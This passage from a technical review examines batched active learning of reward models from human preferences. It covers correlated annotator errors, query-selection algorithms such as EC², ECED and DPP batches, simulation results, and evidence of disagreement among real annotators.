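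Optimal design adds up V as if the errors in the answers were independent, so it understates the standard error when they are positively correlated. For n answers about the same ψ with error correlation ρ, the true standard error is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the calculated one. With ten answers and ρ = 0.3, that factor is 1.9, and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contains it about 69% of the time. With 100 answers, the interval contains it about 28% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the interval less trustworthy because it shrinks much faster than the real error. Liu and colleagues likewise warn in their survey that uncertainty estimates for reward models have to account for dependence between comparisons.

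### A batch continues after a bad answer

Unlike a sequential learner, a batched learner can't respond to a suspicious answer until the batch is finished. When the threshold has 1,024 possible positions and the learner has two rounds of 31 queries, the first round should place the threshold in one of 32 blocks. If the answer at the edge of the correct block is wrong, the learner searches the neighbouring block instead. All 31 queries in the second round are then on the same side of the threshold, and all 31 answers are the same.

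A sequential learner in the wrong block would also get answers that all point to the same end of the block, but five of them would give it as much reason for doubt as 31 batched answers. If the block were correct, five bisection answers would all point to that end with probability 1/32, and so would 31 batched answers. The sequential learner can therefore return to the doubtful question after five queries.

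One advantage of batches is that a single mistake in the first round makes the answers contradict each other, unless it occurs at one of the two points beside the threshold. Bisection has no such check, because every sequence of answers leads to some position. Shared errors can remove this advantage. If a mistake beside the threshold also affects the neighbouring queries, the wrong answers form an unbroken run, which looks the same as a threshold somewhere else.

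When responses are ranked by pivot, later rounds can't correct a mistake made in the first. In the first round, annotators compare one response, the pivot, with all the others. Later rounds sort the two resulting groups separately, so they never compare responses from different groups. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates that when an annotator wrongly compares a response with the pivot, the number of pairs put in the wrong order equals the difference between their ranks. If the pivot has rank 50 and the response has rank 10, that is 40 pairs.

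A shared error can do less damage than this. Suppose annotators overrate the pivot and prefer it to the ten responses that should be just above it. All ten comparisons are wrong and ten pairs end up in the wrong order, but only the pivot is misplaced, so the number of wrong answers is a poor measure of the harm.

### Making the errors part of the hypothesis

A learner that knows how errors arise can try to infer them along with w. Golovin and colleagues do this by replacing each candidate for w with a family of copies. In their simplest example, exactly one of N answers is wrong, and the learner doesn't know which. Each candidate becomes N copies, each with a different answer reversed, and the copies share the candidate's probability equally. If every pair of candidates disagrees on at least three queries, the full set of answers still identifies the right family.

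The worst instance for greedy halving has n copies and n queries, and query t has a positive answer only if copy t is the true one. The first n − 1 copies belong to one family and the last forms its own, so query n alone identifies the true copy's family. Halving gives all n queries the same score. EC² counts only pairs of copies from different families, and weights each pair by the product of the two copies' probabilities. With n = 100, query 100 eliminates all of this weight, while any other query eliminates 2% of it on average.

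Other common rules also fail. Greedily choosing queries to maximize information gain about the family can require on the order of n/log n times as many queries as the optimum, because some queries are useful only together. In a simulation where the learner had to identify how people choose between lotteries, Golovin and colleagues found that halving did significantly worse than asking random questions. The simulated choices had independent logistic noise, so halving can fail even without shared errors.

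Fully shared errors make the families smaller. Suppose one misunderstanding would reverse every answer in a pool of 100 queries. Each candidate then needs two copies, compared with 2^100 if errors are independent. With 1,000 equally likely candidates and a 20% chance of error, the corrected bound for EC², 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), falls from about 1,350 times the optimum to 72 times. Neither bound is useful with only 100 queries, but known dependence makes the problem easier.

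When every answer is reversed, however, the answers for w are identical to the correct answers for −w. If the prior allows both, no number of ordinary preference queries with the same reversal can distinguish them, but a check question or answers from a round with a different source of error can. When the answers cannot determine w, Golovin and colleagues have the learner aim for the decision it would make after seeing every answer in the pool.

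*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* goes further by allowing random noise on top of a hidden cause. In its medical example, a doctor chooses a treatment using tests whose results depend on the patient's condition. The results are independent given the condition, but not given only the best treatment. The method could be adapted to annotators, although the paper does not do so. The hidden cause would be w together with whether the annotators misread the instructions, and the target would be w alone.

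The paper's guarantee requires each query to have the same noise level under every hidden cause. A full reversal satisfies this, because an annotator who goes from being right 90% of the time to 10% of the time still gives the less likely answer 10% of the time. Fatigue that raises the error rate from 10% to 40% violates this requirement.

The paper's algorithm, ECED, weights pairs as EC² does but corrects for noise when it scores a query. Without the correction, a purely random test can look useful. In an example with three hidden causes, a fair coin flip appears to remove 0.18 of weight, while an informative, noise-free test removes 0.112. With the correction, the coin flip scores zero and the informative test still scores 0.112. The flaw in the uncorrected score resembles the one that leads volume removal to favour identical options.

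To reach an error probability below δ with n hidden causes, ECED needs at most on the order of

(k / (1 − 2ε)²) × (log(kn/δ) × log(n/δ))²

queries. Here ε is the highest noise level of any query, and k is the number of queries that the best strategy may need to reach an even lower error probability. The noise term is 1.6 for 10% errors, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%. For k = 20, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithms contribute a factor of about 16,000, so the bound is no help in planning a labelling budget. ECED did better than the other methods in a simulated preference task with 20 possible targets. But it asks one query at a time, and the paper proves nothing about batches.

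### When asking again returns the same mistake

Persistent errors are easiest to study in sorting. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assume that each pair of items gets only one answer and that errors on different pairs are independent. No method can then reliably recover the true order of a long list. When two items are next to each other in the true order, only their direct comparison helps to order them, because every other item is above both or below both. With 64 responses and a 10% error rate, even an ideal method that sees all 2,016 comparisons gets about six of the 63 neighbouring pairs wrong on average.

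Still, the ranking that best fits the answers is close to the true order. Braverman and Mossel prove that no item in it is likely to be more than on the order of log n places from its true position, and that the distances add up to only on the order of n. A version of their method needs on the order of n log n comparisons. However, the computing time grows as a power of n. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that the proof allows an exponent of about 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, where p is the error rate, or about 270,000 at p = 0.1.

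Geissmann and colleagues reach the same accuracy in time proportional to n log n when every comparison has the same error rate, below 25%. They also prove that persistent errors prevent any algorithm from reducing the displacements to a lower order of growth.

If errors were independent each time a question was repeated, a learner could recover the exact order with high probability, also using on the order of n log n comparisons. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives the minimum constant factor. At a 10% error rate, the minimum for long lists is about 2.3 n log₂ n comparisons, compared with about n log₂ n when there are no errors.

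In the earlier knockout tournament, asking each comparison seven times reduced the chance of eliminating the best response to 1.6%, assuming independent errors. If the errors are persistent, the repeats change nothing. The best response has to win six matches at 90% each, so it is eliminated 47% of the time. Sending each comparison to seven different people restores the benefit if those people err independently.

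Persistent errors harm reward learning less than they harm sorting. Many different pairs test the same weight, so instead of repeating a question, the learner can ask about a new pair with almost the same ψ. This works only if similar queries do not share their errors.

### When a diverse batch protects the learner

Diversity helps when similarity between queries causes the shared error. Suppose three queries about speed use the same confusing scene, each answer is correct 80% of the time, and the errors are fully shared. All three answers are then wrong together 20% of the time. If the queries use three unrelated scenes and the errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 10% of the time.

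But the diversity methods may remove these useful variants. The three scenes can have nearly the same ψ, because ψ records only the features in the reward model, and a truck that blocks the view may not be one of them. To protect against this kind of error, a project should vary what annotators see, but the distance between ψ vectors is an unreliable measure of that variation.

The order of the options matters as well. Suppose the interface makes people more likely to choose whichever option is on the left. Asking a query twice in the same order repeats this bias, while swapping the options makes it push in opposite directions. The Gaussian model can represent this if the covariance matrix of the errors, N, replaces σ²I:

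G(A) = ½ log det(I + N⁻¹ΨΨᵀ)

Suppose ψ has length 1, the noise variance is 1, and errors that favour the left option have a correlation of 0.5. Two queries with their options in the same order then provide 0.61 bits, while swapping the options in one of them raises this to 1.16 bits. If the errors are independent, both versions provide 0.79 bits. The mirror-image queries that distance-based rules wrongly classify as diverse would therefore help with this kind of error, but not with a misreading that makes people choose the worse option wherever it appears.

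Diverse queries don't protect against an annotator who misreads the instructions for all of them. The effect of such errors depends on who answers which query. Suppose a batch asks about ten unknown signs, five times each, and uses five annotators. Each annotator has a 20% chance of getting everything wrong and is otherwise always right. If each annotator answers all the questions about two of the signs, the learner gets two signs wrong on average. If the same queries are assigned so that each annotator answers one question about every sign, the learner can take majority votes and gets 0.58 signs wrong on average. However, under the second arrangement, there is a 5.8% chance that a majority of annotators misread the instructions and all ten signs are wrong together.

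Language models used as annotators show a similar pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured error correlations among 21 combinations of language models and prompts that labelled products for online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt. Human annotators may differ from each other more or less than these models do.

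If the cause affects a whole round, more annotators do not help either. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of reversing every answer, so a project that asks everything in one round has a 20% chance of total failure. Asking the same questions in three rounds and taking the majority lowers that chance to about 10%, but only if the rounds fail independently. If all three rounds share the same faulty instructions, the risk stays at 20%. To reduce the effect of fatigue, a project can also shuffle the queries separately for each annotator so that similar ones do not all come at the end of a session.

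Diversity can hurt when it fills the batch with unusual queries that people find hard to answer. For example, the next place in the batch might go to a repeat of the earlier query, which people answer with 90% accuracy, or to an unusual query about another part of w. If errors are independent, the repeat adds 0.21 bits, and the unusual query adds more only if people answer it with more than about 76% accuracy. That threshold falls to about 70% if the repeat's errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the errors are fully shared, the repeat adds nothing, so any accuracy better than guessing is enough.

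A learner that doesn't know how accurate answers to the unusual query are can do worse than waste one place in the batch. If it assumes 90% accuracy when the true figure is 60%, it multiplies the odds by 9 after each answer instead of by 1.5. Li and colleagues' experiments only weakly support the idea that unusual options are especially harmful. One of their simulated annotators made mistakes when the two trajectories differed greatly in the forces at a robot's joints. On a simulated walking task, agents learned better from this annotator than from one that made the same share of errors at random.

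## What simulations show about batch methods and batch size

Simulations can help show which batch rule learns fastest in practice, which the proofs do not establish. The experimenter chooses the true weights w, has a program answer queries according to them, and measures how close the learner's estimate comes to w. Bıyık and Sadigh tested the four simpler batch rules this way in 2018. Bıyık and colleagues ran larger tests in 2024 and added DPP selection. Both studies used batches of ten, a pool of 500,000 candidate queries and a shortlist of 200.

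### Alignment and log-likelihood

Both papers measure alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and ŵ, the average w under the learner's belief:

alignment = w_true·ŵ / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If the ψ vectors point equally often in every direction, an estimate with an alignment of 0.90 picks the wrong option in 14% of queries, and one with 0.99 picks it in 4.5%.

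Real pools are less even. If speed and lane-keeping almost always rise together, an estimate that puts the weight on the wrong one has poor alignment but still predicts most answers correctly. Biyik and colleagues mention that other researchers have found drawbacks in alignment, and add a second measure, the log-likelihood of a held-out set of answers. An answer the learned model gave a 90% chance contributes −0.11, and one it gave a 10% chance contributes −2.30. A model that guesses, giving every answer a 50% chance, scores −0.69 per answer.

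Neither measure shows how well a robot would behave if it followed the learned reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of fitting neural-network reward models to simulated preferences. The log-likelihoods differed markedly, but the policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well. A better score on these measures may therefore make little difference to behaviour.

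### Diverse batches beat top-score batches

The 2018 paper's main comparison used an artificial linear system whose control inputs were themselves the features. Simulated users made mistakes according to the logistic formula, and Bıyık and Sadigh averaged the results over ten runs. The batch rules, from worst to best, were top-score selection, medoid selection, boundary medoid selection and successive elimination. All four did better than random queries but worse than asking one query at a time.

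The three diversity rules were significantly better than top-score selection (p < 0.05), and successive elimination was significantly better than medoid selection. The other differences were less certain (p < 0.13). The tests compared the methods at nine points along each of the ten runs. Points on the same run are not independent, so if the tests treated them as 90 separate comparisons, the p-values are too low.

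Bıyık and Sadigh also tested five robotics and control tasks with error-free answers. Successive elimination clearly performed best on two of them, Mountain Car and Tosser (a robot that throws an object towards a basket). On the other three, the batch rules were hard to tell apart.

The 2024 simulations had more statistical power. For each of five environments, Biyik and colleagues drew 100 random reward functions and ran every method on each. The learner asked 60 queries in six batches, or 90 in nine batches for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task with more features. The score was now information gain, and the simulated users made no mistakes. The tests compared the area under the alignment curve, which amounts to the average alignment over the run, so early progress raises it.

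| Method, from best to worst overall | What it significantly beat |
|---|---|
| Greedy DPP selection | Every other method, except on Lunar Lander |
| Successive elimination | Every method below it, except for a tie with simulated annealing on Driver; best of all on Lunar Lander |
| Simulated annealing | Boundary medoids, except on Swimmer, where it lost; medoids and top-score everywhere |
| Boundary medoids | Medoids and top-score everywhere |
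| Medoids | Top-score, except for a tie on Lunar Lander |
| Top-score | Nothing |

Most of these differences had p-values below 0.005. With 100 paired runs, that shows a consistent lead, but it may still be small. Lunar Lander has six features and the other environments have three or four, so the DPP may perform worse with more features, but one environment is too little evidence to tell.

An earlier DPP paper by Bıyık and colleagues reports a similar result on four robotics tasks, where DPP selection significantly beat the four 2018 rules in all but one comparison. The paper's main experiments were on classification, and their results were more mixed. With batches of 15, the DPP was among the best methods on four of six real datasets, and no method was best on all six.

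Medoid selection beat top-score selection even though the 2018 convergence theorem covers top-score selection and not medoid selection. If the other nine queries in a batch achieved nothing, as the theorem's proof assumes, learning would be about equally fast under the three rules that keep the top query (top-score selection, successive elimination and greedy DPP selection). It was not, so those nine queries must matter a good deal. Medoid selection may drop the top query, but this does little harm when the 200 shortlisted queries have nearly equal scores, and it makes the other nine queries less redundant.

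### The joint objective had a weak representative

Simulated annealing was the only method in the 2024 tests that searched directly for the batch with the highest joint information gain. It starts from some batch, changes it at random, and accepts changes for the worse less often as the search goes on. Biyik and colleagues stopped the search after the time their slowest batch method needed. They note that a longer search could find better batches but would defeat the purpose of batching. Simulated annealing may therefore have done worse than the DPP and successive elimination because its search was too short, so the results are not evidence that distance is a better guide than joint information.

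Neither paper tested conditional greedy selection, the method with the 63% guarantee for joint information gain. Computing time is unlikely to have been the obstacle. With 1,000 samples of w, building a batch of ten from a shortlist of 200 takes about 400 million multiplications, even if the program works through every pattern of answers. The tested methods all begin by scoring 500,000 queries on the same 1,000 samples, which takes 500 million evaluations, so conditional greedy selection would have roughly doubled the work at most. It would be useful to know whether it would have beaten the DPP, but these simulations leave that open.

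### Computing time

Batching made the wait between queries much shorter. The table gives the average number of seconds per query.

| Task | One at a time, 2018 | Batches of ten, 2018 | One at a time, 2024 | Batches of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 | 36.4 | about 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 | 69.4 | about 3 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 | 146.3 | about 3 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 | 46.2 | about 3 |
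| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 | – | – |

In the 2024 experiments, the sequential learner was too slow to include on a fifth task, which used a Fetch robot arm. The choice of batch rule hardly affected the time per query. On the Driver task in 2018, top-score selection took 5.4 seconds per query, and successive elimination, which also makes the batch diverse, took 5.5.

For 100 queries on Driver, the 2018 figures add up to 2.2 hours of computing for the sequential learner and nine minutes for the batched one. With the batched learner, there is a wait of about 54 seconds before each set of ten questions.

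Only part of this saving comes from batching. The sequential learner searched a continuous space of trajectories for each query, while the batched learners scored a pool prepared in advance. On Driver, a whole batch of ten took 54 seconds, less than the sequential learner needed for one query. A sequential learner that used the same pool would have to sample w and score the pool before every query, so it would also take roughly 54 seconds per query. On that estimate, batching cut the time per query on Driver by a factor of ten, and the pool cut it by a factor of 1.5. On Swimmer, the pool cut it by a factor of nearly five.

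Biyik and colleagues also plotted learning against time for the first four minutes, and the DPP was clearly ahead of both sequential and random queries. At the speeds in the table, the sequential learner on Driver can ask about seven questions in that time and the DPP about 80. But simulated users answer at once. If a person took ten seconds to watch two trajectories and choose, the sequential learner could ask about five questions and the DPP about 18, which reduces the DPP's advantage from a factor of 12 to 3.6.

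### How much the batches lost

On Lunar Lander and Tosser, the sequential learner did poorly in both papers, and in the 2024 paper the batched DPP learner overtook it. Both papers attribute the sequential learner's poor results to its continuous search, so the comparison on these tasks reflects the difference in search method as well as the effect of batching.

A sequential learner that picks from the same pool would isolate the effect of batching. Biyik and colleagues say that such a learner would do better than their DPP method. Their reported times suggest that running it is feasible, although they say that scoring the whole pool before every query is too slow. A batch took about 30 seconds to generate, so a sequential learner with the same pool should also need about 30 seconds per query, less than the 36 to 146 seconds of the sequential learner they did run. A hundred runs of 60 queries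 would take about 50 hours per environment on one machine, and the runs could go in parallel.

The linear system gives the fairest comparison available. Any combination of features is reachable there, so the continuous search is easier, and 500,000 random queries cover the space well. The sequential learner's lead on that system probably does reflect a disadvantage of batching.

Bıyık and Sadigh also varied the batch size for successive elimination on the linear system, with ten runs per size, and Biyik and colleagues varied it for the DPP on Driver, with 100 runs per size. In both papers, larger batches reduced the computing time per query but increased the number of queries needed. Neither paper states how many extra queries a given batch size requires.

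Two other things changed along with the batch size. The shortlist was always 20 times as long as the batch, so larger batches also drew on lower-scoring queries. The 2018 learner also started with one batch of random queries, so with a batch size of 30 it would start with 30 random queries instead of ten. Part of the apparent disadvantage of large batches may come from these choices.

The loss can at least be bracketed. The 2018 theorem allows a batched learner up to ten times as many answers as its bound for a sequential one. At the other end, the earlier counting argument limits how much any batch of ten can reveal when answers contain no noise, however well chosen it is:

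| Features | Tasks | Most information from ten queries in one batch | Smallest possible increase in queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Swimmer | 5.8 bits | 1.7 times |
| 4 | Driver, Tosser, Fetch | 7.5 bits | 1.3 times |
| 6 | Lunar Lander | 9.3 bits | 1.1 times |

The last column compares these batches with a sequential learner that gets one bit from every query. So even an ideal batch method would need about a third more queries than this learner on Driver.

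The dual active learning simulation by Liu and colleagues suggests that real losses may be near the low end. Batches of 100 raised the average error by 8%. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, about 17% more answers would offset that increase. If the loss were proportional to the batch size, offsetting it would have taken a hundred times as many answers. The loss could be far larger on a task with more consistent answers.

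### One user who never makes a mistake

In all the 2024 simulations, and on every task except the linear system in 2018, the simulated user always chose the option with the higher reward. Biyik and colleagues did this to keep noise from obscuring the differences between methods. The learner still modeled answers as noisy, so repeating a query made it more confident. For example, if a candidate w predicts the wrong answer by a reward gap of 0.5, the program's formula keeps 61% of that candidate's weight after one answer and 37% after a repeat. The added confidence was always justified in these simulations because the user's answers were always correct.

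A simulation in which the user makes no mistakes cannot test whether repeating a query would correct an error or reproduce it. The experiment on the linear system did include mistakes, and the ranking of the rules was the same, but those mistakes were independent and followed exactly the formula the theory assumes.

Each run also had only one user with one fixed w. No simulation in either paper divided a batch among several annotators, let annotators differ in reliability, or gave several answers a common cause of error. The results on time therefore cover only the saving in computation and leave out parallel labelling, which is the main reason for batching in a large labelling project. The published rankings also don't show which rule would do best if errors had a common cause.

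### Reward models for language

The robotics simulations had three to six features, whereas a language model's reward model may have thousands. Experiments on language models have mostly compared active selection with random selection, and none described here compares random, top-score and diversified batches on the same reward model.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) found a benefit from active selection. Their reward model was Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and they trained about 6 million of its 70 million parameters. Prompts came from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and another reward model, PairRM, stood in for the annotators. For each prompt, the program picked the response that scored highest under a random draw from the posterior distribution. It then paired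 that response with a strong rival, with the rival whose chance of losing was most uncertain, or with a compromise between the two.

The program updated its reward model after every 200 answers, in effect using batches of 200. The method did not check for redundancy within a batch, although sampling from a large set of prompts provides some diversity. The table gives the share of test comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

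| Training answers | Runs | Random pairs | Active selection, five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 57.7% to 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 58.7% to 63.5% |

Active selection was ahead at every setting. Still, guessing would score 50%, and with 500 test prompts the first row has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The second row comes from a single run, in which random selection did worse with 3,500 answers than with 1,400. That drop suggests differences of a few points could be chance. The best of the five settings also changed between the two experiments, so a project could not have known in advance which to use.

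Zhao and Jun used a stronger design to test their own selection method against baselines that included random selection. They trained the last layer of a reward model on recorded human preferences from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in batches of 50, and repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. They then tested each reward model by having it pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks.

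They express the difference from each baseline as a percentage of that baseline's gain over a randomly chosen response, so a small rise in score can appear as a large percentage. For example, if a random response scores 1.00 on average, the baseline's picks score 1.20 and the new method's picks score 1.25, the improvement is 25%, although the score has risen by only 0.05.

In other experiments, random selection performed well or best. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) has the clearest result on large batches. The task was to rank 1,056 stories using comparisons made by two language models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. There were about 1.1 million possible comparisons, counting both orders of each pair. The program selected up to 1% of them in batches of 100 or 400.

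With both judges, large batches chosen by an uncertainty-based baseline did significantly worse than random ones, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity within each batch. Smaller batches helped, but the baseline still did worse than the paper's preferred score, the probability that a comparison would change the order of the stories. Results with that score depended much less on batch size, so a better score for individual queries can apparently prevent some of the redundancy that a diversity rule is meant to remove. The experiment ranked a fixed set of texts and did not train a reward model.

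*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random pair selection with an uncertainty-based rule at the same labelling budget, and concludes that random selection is hard to beat. It studies online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference answers without a separate reward model. In each step, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, a selection rule picks pairs, an automated judge labels them, and the model learns from the labels.

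The last stage of the uncertainty-based rule picks the pairs with the largest reward gap under the current model. Volume removal would instead favour pairs with small gaps. Pairs with large gaps are mainly useful when the model's confident predictions are wrong. The rule also ranks pairs individually, so any diversity in the batch has to come from the prompts.

Random selection may be harder to beat in language tasks than in robotics. Biyik and colleagues attribute its poor results on robots to redundant queries, and random trajectories described by four features can easily be similar. Random prompts from a large dataset already cover many subjects. Active selection also depends on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which is harder to obtain for a large network than for a model with four weights.

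Zhou and Biyik's results support the point about uncertainty estimates, although their reward models were small networks for simulated control tasks. They asked 60 queries one at a time, so the paper has no results on batches. They compared active selection by information gain with random selection for each of five ways of representing uncertainty. The figures are differences between the two in normalised area under the log-likelihood curve, averaged over 12 tasks.

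| How the learner represents uncertainty | Advantage of active over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Their own subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Despite its large gain, the ensemble ended up behind the subspace method, which did about as well with random queries as with active ones. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with either of two other common uncertainty scores, active selection no longer beat random selection for the two best methods.

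The subspace method also weakens the argument that batches are needed because updates are slow. It tracks uncertainty in 200 directions instead of over all the network's weights, and each update uses only the newest answer. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as sampling the last layer. They say it is unclear whether updates would be this fast for large reward models. If they were, there would be little reason to use batches with a single annotator, and the case for batches would depend on how many people label at once.

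## What data from real annotators show

Bıyık and Sadigh followed their simulations with a small user study. Ten people who had not seen the tasks before each answered 150 queries about driving and 150 about tossing a ball at two baskets, for a total of 3,000 answers. Bıyık and Sadigh used successive elimination with volume removal to choose the queries in batches of ten, and learned a separate w for each person. They say the study was mainly meant to show that their method can learn human preferences.

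### Ten people and two tasks

In the driving task, participants had to aim for safety and efficiency. After 70 answers, or seven rounds, the learned rewards produced sensible driving in a test scenario where the speed was fixed and the program chose only the steering. In the tossing task, participants could aim for whichever basket they liked, and about 100 answers were enough for the robot's throws to look reasonable.

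Biyik and colleagues call this convergence "qualitative" because they judged it by watching the behaviour. Nobody knows a real person's true w, so they could not compute alignment. They could have tested how well each learned reward predicted held-out answers, but they report no such test for the participants.

The study had no comparison group. Random queries might also have produced sensible driving after 70 answers, or they might have needed 300, and a sequential learner might have needed 40. The study didn't measure the volume removed, so it can't test the convergence theorem. It also didn't test parallel labelling, because each person answered all of their own queries.

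Eight of the ten participants had similar driving preferences. Of the remaining two, one would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and the second regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The program was less certain about the weights of these two participants.

In the tossing task, three people preferred the near basket and seven preferred the far one. Some of the seven would rather see the ball thrown far past the near basket than into it, because that at least counted as an attempt at the far one. Others were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and the program's estimates of their weights ended up less certain.

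These cases resemble the dependent errors discussed earlier. If the driver who saw near misses was misjudging the scene, he probably made the same mistake in every similar query, and the program would have inferred that he cared little about collisions. Queries about throws that land between the baskets are likewise all hard for the same reason.

The tossing results also show how pooling people's answers could mislead a project. Suppose each query offers one throw into each basket and goes to a random participant. The far basket would win 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 under the logistic formula. The program would learn a mild preference for the far basket, even though each of the ten people might strongly prefer one basket or the other.

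### How often annotators disagree

Larger datasets show how common such differences are when people compare language model responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After excluding pairs on which people had only slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

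They also report Cohen's κ, which was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. κ is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, and the version used here penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. As a rough guide, two people who each pick the better of two options 76% of the time, with independent errors, would have a κ of 0.27.

Published agreement can look much higher. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a κ of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but they also calculated κ after keeping only the three labels that agreed most for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart.

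This kind of filter can create agreement where there was none. If five people guess at random between two options, at least three must give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3 because annotators chose from a six-point scale and some pairs had only three labels before filtering. Still, a κ of 0.89 measures agreement among the labels that were kept, and is little evidence of how often two annotators would agree.

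### Differences in taste and differences in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also classified the causes of disagreement by hand, allowing more than one cause for each pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are approximate because the researchers' agreement on the causes had a κ of only about 0.6. The last row covers pairs where a response contained a mistake that some annotators missed or considered less serious. Most of the other causes are differences in what people want. Experts can disagree for this reason too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines mental-health professionals' evaluations of AI responses and attributes their disagreements to different clinical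 philosophies.

Differences in taste can break the independence assumption even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half of the annotators always prefer the longer response and half always prefer the shorter one. Ten answers about length from one person all favour the same side, while single answers from ten people are independent and split about evenly. A learner with a single w for everyone would treat both sets as equally good evidence, although the first describes only one person.

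Queries chosen by an active learner may also produce more disagreement than these averages suggest. Volume removal seeks queries for which the model gives each answer an equal probability. If the model is well calibrated to a mixed population, those are the queries on which people are most divided. However, Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted preferences about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A learner relying on such predictions would have trouble identifying contested queries.

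HelpSteer3 provides some evidence that labels cluster by the company that recruits the annotators. Annotators from one company labelled the general, science and coding prompts, and most often called one response "better". Annotators from another labelled the multilingual prompts, and their combined ratings were most often near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. The two explanations can't be separated because the companies labelled different prompts.

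The same dataset shows little sign of a general preference for whichever response comes first. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −0.003, and the category average furthest from zero was −0.13, for code. But an average near zero could also result from some annotators favouring the first response and others the second.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions can show whether an annotator's errors are persistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings that the same person had given to two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs, although some of those pairs differed in meaning.

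For PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 the annotator had no real preference to report. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the annotator had formed a view on the spot. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

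So annotators' errors are not fully persistent, and repeating a question can add some information. But these are ratings of single items, and a 15-point shift may not change which of two responses a person would choose. Consistent answers may also be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every consistency check. Repeating questions to the same annotator therefore cannot detect a misreading of the instructions that affects all their answers.

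The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because a person who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a project that removes inconsistent annotators may also change the preferences it learns. Removing them from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project could not easily screen for it in advance.

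The evidence on how labeling changes over time is weaker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue and gradual changes in an annotator's standards among the influences on preference labels, and recommends periodic checks. The agreement rates above are averages over whole datasets, so they can't show whether mistakes cluster late in a session.

### High agreement can come from shared mistakes

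None of these rates measures error correlation directly. *TaP* (2025), which had people and language models label 300 pairs, found that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and language models over 90%. Either figure could come from accurate annotators or from annotators who make the same mistakes:

| Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy if errors are independent | Error correlation if accuracy is 80% |
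|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.69 |

Researchers need to know the correct answers to separate the two explanations. Kohli estimated how correlated human errors are on questions about how two sentences are logically related, again taking the majority of 100 annotators as correct. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. On the same questions, the errors of nine language models had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39.

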